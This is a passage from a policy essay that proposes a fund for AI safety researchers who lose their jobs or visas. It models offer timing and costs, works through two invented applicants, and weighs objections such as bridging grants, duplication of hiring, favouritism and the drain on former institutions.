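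Sending all 35 offers at once would be risky even if the 58 percent acceptance rate were exactly right. If the candidates decided independently, there would be a nearly even chance of more than 20 acceptances, and each extra person would cost $450,000 the fund did not have. The fund would do better to send 20 offers, wait four weeks, and offer the unfilled places to the next people on the list. At 58 percent, about 12 of the first 20 would accept and about 5 of the next 8, leaving three places to fill after two months. Hosts would have to hold posts open only for people with a current offer.

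Late visa refusals would still leave gaps, and arrivals would be spread out. *The first American 'scientific refugees' arrive in France* (Goury-Laffont, 2025) reports that the eight researchers Aix-Marseille presented in late June 2025 were still in the final stage of joining. The university had 31 by January 2026.

### Two invented applicants

Ruth is 46 and British. She led a safety team at an AI company in London until the company merged the team into a product group and ended her post. She has published about thirty papers, and every funder in the field knows her.

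Marek is 26 and Polish. He worked for the same company in California for eighteen months on an H-1B visa and lost his job in the same reorganization. He has no doctorate or publications, and his three reports on an unreleased model are confidential.

If the fund ranked candidates by merit, Ruth would come first and it would spend $450,000 on her. Under the four criteria she gets nothing, because two institutes offer her jobs within two weeks. The fund instead asks her to act as a referee and to name people from her old team who are still looking for work. If her research could not continue without the company's unreleased model, a grant would not help her much, and the fund could only ask the company to give her access.

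Marek has 60 days. The protection budget pays him $19,200 for three months while a lawyer looks for a visa. An American employer might have to pay $100,000 to bring him back if he goes home and the September 2025 order is still in force. He moves to Warsaw in the seventh week.

Ruth has read Marek's reports and can say they are good, but he still needs work that other people can read. He can produce it with models that anyone can use. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with such models, and over 80 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. Marek might take longer, because Anthropic selected those fellows and gave them mentors.

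A non-profit in London takes him on to work remotely. At MATS's rates for technical work, he costs $268,800 a year. The fund pays all of that in the first year and $134,400 in the second, a total of $403,200. The non-profit pays the other $134,400 in the second year and tells him by month 15 whether it will keep him. If it does, it must pay the full $268,800 in the third year.

The plan works for Marek because Ruth knows his work. Without her he would have no referee, fail the second criterion and get only three months' living costs and a lawyer. The fund could offer people in that position a four-month paid trial, which would produce work for two referees to read. At MATS's technical rates the trial would cost up to $89,600, about a fifth of the cost of a full place.

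Marek would also need to have heard of the fund before he lost his job, but most 26-year-olds with a good salary won't register for help they don't expect to need. Training programmes could routinely register their fellows, with permission, while they still have everyone's contact details.

### Objections

#### Paying people to stay may be cheaper

The Packard Foundation's *New Emergency Relief Fund Helps Packard Fellows Continue Research* describes a $3.3 million fund for scientists whose US federal grants had been disrupted or cancelled. The fund awarded each scientist up to $75,000, plus indirect costs, mainly to keep postdoctoral researchers in their laboratories. The money for one $450,000 place would cover six of the largest grants. The Kavli Foundation is similarly raising its number of fellowships for early-career scientists from 5 to as many as 20, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies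 selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding*.

When a researcher's funding has ended but their employer wants to keep them, the fund should pay for them to stay there with a bridging grant before it considers moving them. Most of the Future Fund's grantees were in this position. A bridging grant does not help someone whose employer has closed the team or whose visa has expired, and it may be wasted if no other funder appears before it runs out. The fund would learn from its records how many bridging grants had only delayed a move.

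#### The fund may duplicate ordinary hiring

A senior researcher like Ruth doesn't need a rescue fund, because safety organizations are hiring anyway. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced that the research non-profit would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. About 80 percent of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, by the programme's own count, and about three-quarters of its fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months.

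The fellowships suit displaced junior researchers less well than they seem to, because they start on fixed dates and are short. Someone who loses a post just after a fellowship begins may wait months for the next one. MATS's main programme lasts 12 weeks and Anthropic's lasts four months. The fund can reduce duplication by applying the fourth criterion strictly. If most of the applicants it rejects on merit or because it lacks the money have safety jobs six months later, the objection is right, and the trustees should close the research budget but keep the protection budget for people with visa trouble.

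Hosts also have to be able to take over the salaries. For 20 places, they would pay a total of $3 million in the second year and $6 million a year after that. That seems possible while the field is growing, but a general fall in donations, like the one in late 2022, would hit the hosts just as they took on the full cost.

#### It may favour the funder's own circle

The Rockefeller Foundation did most for scholars it had already funded. *Organized Rescue Operations in Europe and the United States, 1933-1945* (2011) finds that American foundations, universities and research institutions mainly supported people they saw as having "the greatest potential usefulness for the United States". A few dozen people decide on most AI safety grants, so an officer would often know the applicant, the referee and the host. Step 6 makes this worse because it has grantees recommend their friends.

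No rule can fully prevent this, because somebody who knows the work has to judge it. The fund could require one referee who has never shared an employer or a funder with the applicant, and treat a grantee's recommendation as a reason to read an application but not to approve it. It should also publish how many applicants and how many grantees its donor had supported before. If the donor had supported a fifth of the applicants but half of the grantees, the trustees would need to explain the difference.

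#### It may drain the place people leave

Berton said that when Aix-Marseille receives a researcher, it also gains postdocs, doctoral students and a wider circle of collaborators. The researcher's former institution loses many of the same people and connections. If a government institute narrowed its work and the fund then hired its five best evaluators, the remaining staff would be less able to resist further cuts, and the government might not replace those who left.

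The objection has little force against helping people who have already lost their jobs, since the institution let them go. It is much stronger against helping researchers whom a company has moved to other work but still employs. Some of them may do more for safety by staying, and the fund can't easily judge this from outside, so it should wait until they have decided to leave and never approach them first. The SPSL staff gave similar advice in 1937, and it turned out to be bad for Jews in Germany. If a government began to persecute safety researchers, the fund would have to drop the rule at once and offer help to people who still had their posts.
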